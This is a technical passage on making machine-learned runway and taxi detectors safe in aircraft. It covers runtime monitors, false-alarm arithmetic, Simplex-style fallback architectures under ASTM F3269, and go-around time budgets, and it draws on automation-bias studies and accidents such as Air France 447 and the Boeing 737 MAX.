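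An ensemble runs several networks on the same image and measures how much their outputs differ. Suppose five networks place a runway corner at horizontal pixel positions 510, 511, 511, 512 and 511. These positions differ by at most 2 pixels, so a monitor with a 5-pixel threshold accepts them. On an unfamiliar runway, the same networks might output 496, 511, 530, 503 and 518, a range of 34 pixels, and the monitor would reject the result. In this example, gaps in the training data affect each network differently, so an ensemble can reveal some epistemic uncertainty that a single network's output would not show.

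Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and the monitor misses any error they share. Dario and colleagues include ensembles in their classification but did not test one on runway images.

### A monitor of internal features

The landing model that Valentin and colleagues described in 2026 gives four corner positions even when the image contains no runway. They built a monitor for this problem from the 512 internal patterns they had also used to look for shortcuts. The monitor starts from a negative number, adds a positive weight for each relevant pattern that is active, and uses a logistic formula to convert the total into a probability that the image contains what the model needs.

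For example, if the starting number is −3 and three active patterns have weights of 1.5, 2 and 1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82 per cent. With no active patterns, the probability is 5 per cent. The monitor therefore accepts an image only if enough of the expected patterns are present.

The researchers tested the monitor on two sets of cropped images. One set contained the runway, and in the other all four runway corners lay outside the picture. Using only 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one random image from each set, it would assign the higher probability to the one with the runway 96 per cent of the time. The researchers had classed about 78 per cent of the selected patterns as content rather than style.

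The experiment showed that the network's internal values indicate whether a runway is in the picture. The test included no cases of a badly placed corner, the wrong parallel runway or an error in fog, so it did not show whether the values indicate those errors too. The score of 0.96 does not give the false-alarm rate at any particular threshold. The researchers derived the 512 patterns from the same collection of test images, so the test was not fully independent.

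One advantage of this method over an ensemble is that engineers can see which expected patterns were missing when the monitor rejected an image. The patterns may change when developers retrain the network, and Valentin and colleagues leave the question of how stable the patterns are to future work. Valentin and colleagues use "out of model scope" for images that lack the internal features the model relies on, while Dario and colleagues use it for images the model gets wrong.

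### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector makes one dangerous error per 1,000 approaches. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these errors and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of sound approaches. Over 100,000 approaches, the results are:

- 100 approaches have a dangerous error. The monitor catches 95 and misses 5.
- 99,900 approaches are sound. The monitor raises a false alarm on 999 of them.

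Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 (8.7 per cent) are true. False alarms outnumber true ones because sound approaches are far more common than dangerous errors. A pilot who flew 200 approaches a year would have about two false alarms a year and about one true alarm every five years, which could affect how the pilot responds to the next alarm.

Improving the detector makes the aircraft safer, but it also makes each alarm from the monitor less likely to be correct. If the detector made only one dangerous error per 100,000 approaches, the same monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one.

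A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per approach is also much harder to achieve than 1 per cent per image. If each camera frame had an independent 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm, an approach with 600 frames would almost always include at least one. If the monitor waited for three alarms in a row, only about 0.06 per cent of approaches without a detector error would have a false alarm. But false alarms, like detector errors, can come in runs, and waiting delays the response to a real error. In the runway experiment, even the best single monitor rejected 8 per cent of the images that the detector had got right.

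### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. The table shows three possible settings for a monitor over the same 100,000 approaches.

| Setting | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | About 100 | 20 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 5 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 1 |

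Moving from the lenient to the middle setting prevents 15 missed errors but adds about 900 false alarms, or 60 for each missed error prevented. Moving to the strict setting prevents only four more and adds about 1,000 false alarms for each. The strict setting is worth choosing only if a missed error causes more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

That ratio depends on the situation. On a clear day, a false alarm may do very little harm, because the pilots can continue visually. In fog, it may force them to abandon the approach, but a missed error is also far more dangerous than on a clear day. Engineers therefore need to estimate both harms for each phase of flight, and may need more than one threshold.

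They also need examples of dangerous errors to estimate how many the monitor will catch. With only normal data, they can set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, but even that rate may not hold on new data. Dario and colleagues give a 1 per cent cut-off as an example for their out-of-distribution monitor. If they used that cut-off at both ends of all four measures, the monitor should have rejected at most about 8 per cent of images like those in training. It rejected 19 per cent of the uncorrupted test images, which showed different runways and included some views from outside the ODD.

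### The assurance a monitor needs

A monitor can be useful even if it is much less reliable than the function it protects. If the detector makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, a monitor that catches 95 per cent of these errors reduces the rate of undetected errors to one in 20,000 approaches. Testers could support the 95 per cent figure with as few as 59 errors, if the monitor caught every one. But those errors would have to be representative of the ones that occur in service, and moving runway corners by a fixed distance does not ensure that.

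If the safety case relies on the monitor to stop a hazardous error, a missed alarm contributes to a hazardous failure condition, so the monitor needs a correspondingly high assurance level, whether engineers wrote its rules or trained it on data. A monitor that only gives an extra warning that the safety case does not rely on could have a lower level. Engineers would still have to consider its false alarms, because losing guidance just above the runway can be dangerous in itself.

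EASA's guidance allows the safety analysis to assign different assurance levels to different "AI/ML constituents", its term for groups of hardware and software that contain a trained model. It does not allow a reduction for parts within one constituent. A separately trained monitor with its own sensor might qualify as a separate constituent. This would be harder to argue for a monitor that reads the detector's internal values, because retraining the detector would change those values and could make the monitor invalid. Where the safety case depends on independence, EASA also expects developers to check that errors are uncorrelated.

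Monitors with explicit rules are easier to approve. Engineers can trace each limit in an ODD monitor to a requirement, and they can verify the arithmetic of a geometric check by conventional methods. But the geometric check relies on uncertainty estimates from a network, so verifying the check's code is not enough. Engineers could use fixed uncertainties instead, but the check would be too lenient for some images and too strict for others.

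At levels A and B, where EASA will not initially accept learned components, the monitor has to be conventional software.

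## Fallback systems and the time they need

When a monitor rejects a runway detector's output, the aircraft needs guidance from another source. This fallback can be much simpler than the detector because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the landing. Some engineers argue that a simple, fully checked fallback makes it acceptable to fly with a component that nobody can fully check. This works only if the fallback takes over while the aircraft still has enough height to recover. Late in an approach, it has only a few seconds to do so.

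### The Simplex architecture

The arrangement dates from the 1990s, when control engineers wanted to try new software on a running machine without endangering it. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, Seto and colleagues used the name "Simplex architecture" in 1998, and Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001. It has three parts:

- A complex controller performs well, but engineers cannot show that it is always safe.
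- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it.
- A decision module watches the state of the machine and chooses which controller's commands to use.

*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes an early prototype that balanced a rod on a moving cart. Engineers could load an untested program while the rod was balancing. A decision module used two limits on the rod's angle and the cart's position. The rod would fall beyond the outer limit, so a simple controller took over at a tighter inner limit, while it could still keep the rod from falling.

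Airliners already have related fallbacks, all of them conventional. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists the modes of Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft as normal, alternate and direct law, plus a mechanical backup. After certain failures, the computers drop to a simpler mode that gives the pilots less protection.

### ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns the Simplex idea into requirements for aircraft. It is the second edition of a voluntary industry standard, F3269, that first appeared in 2017. It applies to any "complex function" that developers have not built to accepted aviation standards, which includes most learned components. Four assured parts surround that function:

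- An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
- A safety monitor watches the complex function, the aircraft or both.
- A switch passes on the commands of one source at a time.
- One or more recovery functions, the standard's name for fallbacks, take over when the monitor tells the switch to change source.

The standard sets two limits, like those for the balancing rod. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the "predefined bounds", the whole arrangement has failed. The monitor therefore acts at the inner limit, the trigger threshold.

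Developers may use the complex function only where both a monitor and a fallback are known to work. Suppose an airline flies to 100 runways. If the monitor can check the detector's position at 80 of them and the fallback works at 60, but both work at only 45, the airline could use the detector only at those 45. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the surrounding parts need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If an error by the detector could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A.

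ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. It was written for drones, though parts of it are expected to suit piloted aircraft. Following it does not amount to certification.

### Where to put the switching boundary

An aircraft can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid crossing them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The switching boundary has to exclude such states, so its position depends on what the fallback can do.

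Suppose an aircraft is moving along a runway 45 metres wide with its nose 10 degrees off the centreline. The fallback starts braking in a straight line one second after the monitor triggers it. The table compares a slow aircraft on a dry surface with a faster one on a wet surface. It ignores the aircraft's width.

| | Dry, 5 metres per second | Wet, 25 knots (12.9 metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
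| Assumed braking | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Distance covered during the delay | 5 m | 13 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 6 m | 83 m |
| Sideways movement before stopping | 2 m | 17 m |
| Farthest safe switching point from the centreline | About 20 m | About 6 m |

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a hazard similar to the wet case, in which an aircraft taxis at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility. A boundary that suits the slow aircraft would come far too late for this one.

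Engineers can calculate the boundary in advance or during operation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method for calculating it in advance, in which engineers find every state from which the fallback can recover, then shrink that region by the farthest the system could move between two checks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how a computer can instead simulate, during operation, what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the fallback then took over. Simulation adapts more easily to changing conditions, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that noise can make longer predictions less accurate.

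### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, once the simple controller takes over, it keeps control permanently (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). ASTM F3269 allows the monitor to return control to the complex function when that function behaves acceptably again.

Returning control to the learned component too early can cause rapid switching, or chatter. Suppose a fallback takes over whenever a taxiing aircraft is more than 5 metres from the centreline, and releases control as soon as the aircraft is back within that distance. If the learned component still steers outwards, the two will exchange control every few seconds. Engineers could return control only after the aircraft has stayed within 2 metres of the centreline for 10 seconds and the component's estimates agree with another sensor.

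Hobbs and colleagues call an arrangement "latched" if the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition is met. A fallback that abandons a landing should be latched. If the runway detector recovered three seconds into the climb and the aircraft resumed its descent, it might no longer have enough runway ahead.

### The case for flying an unassured component

If the fallback always takes over in time and keeps the aircraft within its bounds, the learned component cannot take the aircraft outside them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this guarantee would hold for any primary controller, so developers could retrain the component without repeating the whole safety analysis. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to stop this from affecting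 safety.

A fallback system works only if its monitor can detect the danger. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The effects of those faults appear in the machine's measured position and speed. A runway detector, however, supplies the position measurement itself. If that measurement is wrong by 30 metres and the monitor uses it too, the aircraft appears to be exactly on course. The monitor therefore needs an independent measurement of position, which is not available at some runways.

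The switching boundary must also leave enough room to stop. If engineers assumed dry braking of 2 m/s² for the aircraft at 25 knots, they would put the boundary about 13 metres from the centreline. On a wet surface with half the braking, an aircraft that switched to the fallback there would stop about 7 metres beyond the edge of the runway, even though the monitor, switch and brakes all worked as designed.

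A fallback must work in the conditions that caused the component to fail. If a camera-based landing system fails in fog, a second camera system would be a poor fallback. Climbing away is better because it requires thrust, attitude and altitude but no view of the runway.

Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving each component its own monitor and fallback does not make the whole system safe, because the components interact. For example, a fallback that makes an aircraft climb away from terrain could put it in another aircraft's path.

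*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement for a verified fallback. Its method checks each proposed recovery path before relying on it. If the next proposal fails the check, the aircraft follows the last path that passed. The paper proves that neural networks used this way prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the run-time check, which needs an accurate model of the aircraft and correct measurements.

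Even with a good fallback, the component's own reliability matters. If the fallback has to take over once in 100 hours and fails once in 10,000 takeovers, the aircraft is lost about once in a million hours. To meet the ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same fallback could be needed only once in 100,000 hours. ASTM tells designers not to use a fallback to make up for poor design, and EASA would still require the component's full assurance level.

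### A time budget from 200 feet

The fallback also has to act in time. At 140 knots on a 3-degree path, an aircraft descends about 12.4 feet per second, so at 200 feet it is about 16 seconds from touchdown. If the runway detector begins to give a wrong position at that height and the fallback is an automatic go-around, the aircraft has to stop descending and begin to climb away within those 16 seconds.

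| Step | Time | Height lost | Height left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects and confirms the error | 3 s | 37 ft | 163 ft |
| The system switches and commands a go-around | 1 s | 12 ft | 151 ft |
| The engines accelerate while the descent continues | 5 s | 62 ft | 89 ft |
| The nose rises and the descent stops | 4 s | 24 ft | 65 ft |

The aircraft starts to climb after 13 seconds, from a lowest height of about 65 feet. The times for detection and switching are assumptions. FAA engine rules allow engines up to 5 seconds to go from flight idle to 95 per cent of take-off thrust, though engines on a stable approach usually run above idle and respond sooner. The last step assumes a gentle upward acceleration of 0.1 g.

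The remaining 65 feet would allow about 5 more seconds for detection. From 100 feet, the other three steps use about 98 feet, which leaves almost no time for detection. An autopilot could raise the nose without waiting for thrust. That would cut the height needed for those steps to about 36 feet, but the aircraft would lose speed until thrust built up.

Slow errors are the hardest to detect in time. Suppose the detector's position drifts sideways by 1 metre per second, and the monitor compares it with another source and triggers when the two differ by 10 metres. Detection takes 10 seconds, during which the aircraft descends 124 feet. It loses another 98 feet during the other steps, for a total of 222 feet, so an aircraft that was at 200 feet when the drift began would reach the ground before it started to climb. A lower trigger would save time but cause more false alarms. Some aircraft can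 touch the runway during a go-around and still climb away safely, but if the position is wrong, the wheels might touch down beside the runway.

### Safe states in flight

A car or a taxiing aircraft can usually stop. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the safe controller typically performs a simple halt or another conventional manoeuvre. A fixed-wing aircraft in flight has to keep moving, because its wings produce enough lift only above a minimum speed. Its safe states are manoeuvres it can sustain, in most cases only until the fuel runs out.

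| Phase | Safe state | What the fallback needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Steady flight or a circle, clear of terrain and traffic | Flight controls, attitude, altitude and fuel |
| Approach | A climb away from the runway, then a hold or diversion | Thrust, height and a clear path |
| Take-off, below decision speed | A stop on the runway | Brakes and enough runway ahead |
| Take-off, above decision speed | A continued take-off and climb | Thrust and control of direction |
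| Landing roll | A stop on the pavement | Brakes and control of direction |
| Taxiing | A stop clear of active runways | Brakes and a rough knowledge of position |

Pilots calculate the decision speed before take-off. Above it, they can no longer count on stopping before the runway ends, so the safe response to the same fault can change from stopping to continuing the take-off within a second.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in circles as a safe state for fixed-wing aircraft. At 140 knots and 25 degrees of bank, a circle is about 2.3 kilometres wide and takes about 100 seconds. Circling gives the crew time to diagnose a fault, but a pilot or an automated system still has to land the aircraft. Some drones have a more drastic fallback that isn't possible with passengers on board. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of cargo drones in which the fallback ends the flight before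 the drone can reach a populated area.

### The TaxiNet experiments

Taxiing is simpler to study because stopping is usually safe. In the simulations described earlier, the aircraft sometimes left the runway because the position estimates from Boeing's TaxiNet were wrong. A monitor that used the same estimates could not reliably have prevented this.

The simplified network described earlier took 128 pixel values as input. A much larger taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes 216,000 values and has about 100 layers and more than two million weights. Industrial partners supplied it for an unmanned aircraft. Both networks pass their estimates to a conventional controller.

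A later paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), models how the errors build up. It sorts TaxiNet's estimates into a small number of positions and headings, then treats the aircraft's motion as a chain of random steps between them. The model can be used to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway, but the result depends on how well the steps represent real motion and on whether errors in successive images are related.

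*SAVER* (2024) tested whether a simulated aircraft could recover after starting 5 metres from the centreline with its nose 10 degrees off. The aircraft taxied 100 metres at 5 metres per second. Its controller calculated the steering correction by adding 0.74 times the estimated distance to 0.44 times the estimated angle, which gives 8.1 degrees at the start if both estimates are right. With random noise added to every pixel, the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90 per cent likelihood. The experiment used a single starting point and one kind of noise, so it does not give a general failure rate.

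*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a way to limit the effects of a neural network's perception errors. It uses conformal prediction to replace the network's single position estimate with a set of positions that should include the true one. A shield then permits only actions that are safe for every position in the set. For example, if the aircraft might be on the centreline or to its left, the shield would forbid a sharp left turn. The network was trained on images from a simulated setup with a robot. In unfamiliar light, the set might not contain the true position, and the shield could then permit a dangerous turn.

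### Safety nets already in service

Aircraft already carry systems that intervene, or prompt the crew to intervene, when normal control is about to fail. The four below use conventional software without machine learning, and they usually back up a human pilot.

| Safety net | Who or what acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | The pilots | Warns of ground ahead and tells the crew to pull up |
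| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | Usually the pilots | Tells the crew to climb or descend away from another aircraft |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance (Auto GCAS) | The system | Levels the wings and pulls up |
| Emergency automatic landing | The system | Flies to an airport and lands |

A warning may come early enough and still fail to prevent a crash. In 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The terrain warning first sounded 38 seconds before impact, but the captain switched it off because he suspected an error in its map. Indonesian investigators found in simulation that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning.

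TCAS depends on two crews following compatible advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, it told a Tupolev crew to climb and a Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

Auto GCAS is the closest of the four to a Simplex fallback, because it takes control from the pilot and later returns it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, less than two years after the US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The student's instructor called three times for him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

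The designers of the automatic ground collision avoidance system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act when less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off.

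The F-16 design does not transfer directly to a landing airliner. Auto GCAS must not activate during landings, which is when a runway detector would need it. It also pulls 5 g, while engineers typically design airliners for 2.5 g. Supporting the aircraft's weight takes 1 g, which leaves the F-16 with 4 g to change its path and the airliner with 1.5 g. At the same speed and dive angle, the airliner would need about 2.7 times as much height to level out.

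Emergency automatic landing has the shortest record. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, for a small single-engined aircraft. Garmin said the system's first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when it landed a King Air near Denver after the aircraft lost cabin pressure. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and chose to let Autoland continue. The system can land and stop an aircraft on a runway, but it relies on satellite navigation, so it would be a weak fallback for a camera system meant to cope with jamming or spoofing.

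These systems face a lower standard than a fallback for an unassured component. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted Auto GCAS more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. If that meant it would prevent 98 of every 100 crashes, it would be an excellent backup for a trained pilot who rarely needs it. But if a learned component made an error that would cause a crash without the system once every 1,000 hours, the system would fail to prevent one crash every 50,000 hours. That rate is 20,000 times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure condition.

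## Pilots as a backup for automation

Pilots have to take over when there is no automatic fallback or the fallback has also failed. If a design relies on the pilots, the FAA requires that they be able to recognise the failure and cope with the workload. This is hard to judge in advance, and Boeing badly misjudged it for the 737 MAX.

### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

Suppose a runway detector steers an aircraft towards a point 30 metres left of the runway. The pilot has to complete four steps to prevent an accident.

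| Step | In this example | What the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Seeing that the guidance and the view outside do not match | A perceptible sign of the error, and attention to spare for it |
| Diagnosing | Working out that the detector is wrong | An independent source, and knowledge of how the detector can fail |
| Deciding | Choosing to abandon the landing | A clear rule, or time to compare the options |
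| Acting | Disconnecting the guidance, adding thrust and raising the nose | Working controls and practised skill |

If a crew had a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four about 81% of the time. The crew also has little time. In the earlier example of a go-around from 200 feet, the command to climb had to come within about 9 seconds of the start of the error. The automatic system took 4 seconds. A pilot would have to notice the error, diagnose it and decide what to do within the same 9 seconds.

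### Bias, complacency, startle and lost skill

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for errors that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of actively looking for information. Complacency is a decline in monitoring because the automation has nearly always worked. The two overlap, and researchers distinguish them differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice. On that view, a pilot shows bias by accepting a recommended airport despite a weather report that contradicts it, and complacency by never opening the report because the system has raised no alert.

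Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, and it can disrupt a pilot's thinking for several seconds. Automation can make startle worse. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) explains that an autopilot may hide a growing problem by correcting for it. When the autopilot disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to deal with the whole problem.

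Pilots' manual skills fade over months or years. Flight computers now do much of the mental work of flying as well as the steering. Their tasks include calculating distance, time and fuel and tracking the aircraft's position, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. In a simulator study by Casner, reported by Inside Science, 16 airline pilots were fairly good at spotting failed instruments but weaker at investigating the cause. Practising only hand-flying might therefore leave pilots weak at diagnosing failures.

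### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

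| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |

The aid improved the overall score, but people who had it missed about 14 times as many of the events it failed to announce as people without it. A backup matters only when the aid fails, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well people can act as one. The students put the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, when the true figure was 94, so blind faith does not explain the result.

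A second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. The students in the co-pilot's role were also doing multiplication problems, so the result does not show that a trained second pilot is useless. Skitka adds that a parallel study of two-pilot crews also found automation bias, but it did not include single pilots for comparison.

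Professional pilots can make the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, yet nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Training to act quickly on a fire warning may partly explain this.

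Van den Eijkel and colleagues studied problems that trigger no alert. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller aircraft, by hand and on autopilot, while ice built up or one engine slowly lost power. With the autopilot on, eight pilots noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two in manual flight. Detection times differed by about eight seconds on average, which narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no difference for the engine failure, probably because the instruments showed the loss of power.

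In the same experiment, every pilot eventually noticed both problems and identified the engine failure, but only six named ice as a plausible cause of the other problem. In automated flight, pilots with their hands on the control column detected the ice 23 seconds earlier on average, because the autopilot's corrections moved the column. Newer fly-by-wire aircraft increasingly have controls that do not move in this way, which removes this cue.

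### Pilots with AI advice

The experiments above used simple conventional aids. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI too, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

The evidence on pilots comes from small simulator studies. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared three versions of an AI system for choosing a diversion airport with a version that had no AI, testing each with eight professional pilots. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred. Without AI, one of the eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic situation. Six, four and three pilots did so with the three AI versions. With groups this small, only the difference between one and six is unlikely to be due to chance.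 In another scenario, the AI made no apparent difference, because almost all the pilots without it chose the same airport anyway.

In *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (2025), Beller, Bjurling and colleagues tested an assistant that warns pilots when an approach is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. A machine-learning component makes the prediction, and the pilot sees the word "STABILIZE". In earlier tests on airline data, the component identified 53 per cent of unstable approaches, and 85 per cent of its warnings were correct. Four pilots then flew a total of 24 approaches in a simulator of a different aircraft type. The component identified one of the eight unstable approaches and gave one false warning.

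Even so, the pilots rated their awareness of the situation at 9.6 out of 11 with the assistant on and 8.2 with it off, a statistically significant difference. The assistant gave only one accurate warning, so accurate warnings cannot explain the difference. Pilots can evidently feel better informed by a system that misses most of what it should detect. The pilots in the study also objected that the message was vague. One estimated that a pilot needs three more seconds to work out which value is wrong, a third of the nine seconds available in the go-around example.

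Explaining the automation's behaviour to pilots has had mixed results. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave 24 US Army aviators several tasks to do at once, with automation that could take over some of them. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons increased workload, reduced comprehension and did not increase trust. Letting the aviators decide when to hand over a task helped more. In *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, Ternus (2026) found that extra transparency did not necessarily raise trust, but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate. This is more useful than raising trust, because pilots are a worse backup when they put more trust in a faulty adviser.

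More evidence may come from a study described in CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three scenarios with and without an AI assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. The researchers were still analysing the data when the article appeared.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the BEA's final report, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The conventional flight-control software detected that the readings disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

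The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its pitch and thrust roughly where they were until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by the time it recovered the crew no longer understood the situation.

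Neither co-pilot identified the stall. The stall warning became misleading, because the software treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading became valid again and the warning returned. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

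Here the automation detected bad data and handed control to the pilots, as a monitor for a learned component might. But the ice that disabled the autopilot also deprived the pilots of their airspeed readings, so the backup lost information for the same reason as the system it was replacing. The pilots also did not choose when to take over, and the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude. Crews on other A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings to ice in cruise and kept control, so the task was possible, but its difficulty varied with the crew and the circumstances.

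### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents began with MCAS, a conventional program that did not hand control over to the pilots. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser when the angle of attack was too high, but it read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. A single activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about 10 seconds. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading.

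A Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which the pilots' manual did not describe, pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly countered it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

After that accident, Boeing told crews to stop such movements with two cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the air loads. The electric trim came back on, MCAS acted again, and the crash killed 157 people. US and French investigators later argued that the Ethiopian report paid too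 little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, including the fact that the engines stayed at take-off thrust.

Boeing's safety assessment had classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. According to the NTSB's 2019 review, Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise and counter the stabiliser's movement. Its simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the false sensor reading that triggered it in the accidents, so the test pilots did not get the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that the accident crews faced. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

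The assessment's assumption about how pilots would respond lowered the failure's severity grade enough to permit a design that depended on one sensor. If the pilots responded differently, a failure of that sensor could destroy the aircraft, and the rules do not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. Boeing's redesign compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome its action.

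Neither the A330 nor the 737 MAX software used machine learning, but the lesson about crew assumptions also applies to systems that do. Their failures could be harder to diagnose. The MAX crews at least had a memorised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself, whereas a learned component could fail in a way for which nobody has written a procedure. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

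### Flights that crews save

The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and reached their destination. Their logbook entry left out the stall warning and their use of the switches, so it gave the mechanics and the next crew little idea of the danger.

Few people would have heard of that flight without the later accident. Accident databases record the cases in which crews failed, but when a crew copes, there may be an incident report or no record at all. Qantas Flight 32 is one well-documented exception. In November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 broke apart and damaged many other systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through failure messages and calculating the landing, then returned to Singapore with all 469 people unhurt.

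In 2019, a NASA team led by Jon Holbrook tried to estimate how often pilots handle malfunctions compared with how often human error contributes to accidents. Observers had found that pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of routine flights. At that rate, pilots would have dealt with malfunctions on almost 49 million of the 244 million flights over ten years. Human error contributed to about 310 accidents in the same period, so crews handled roughly 157,000 malfunctions for each such accident.

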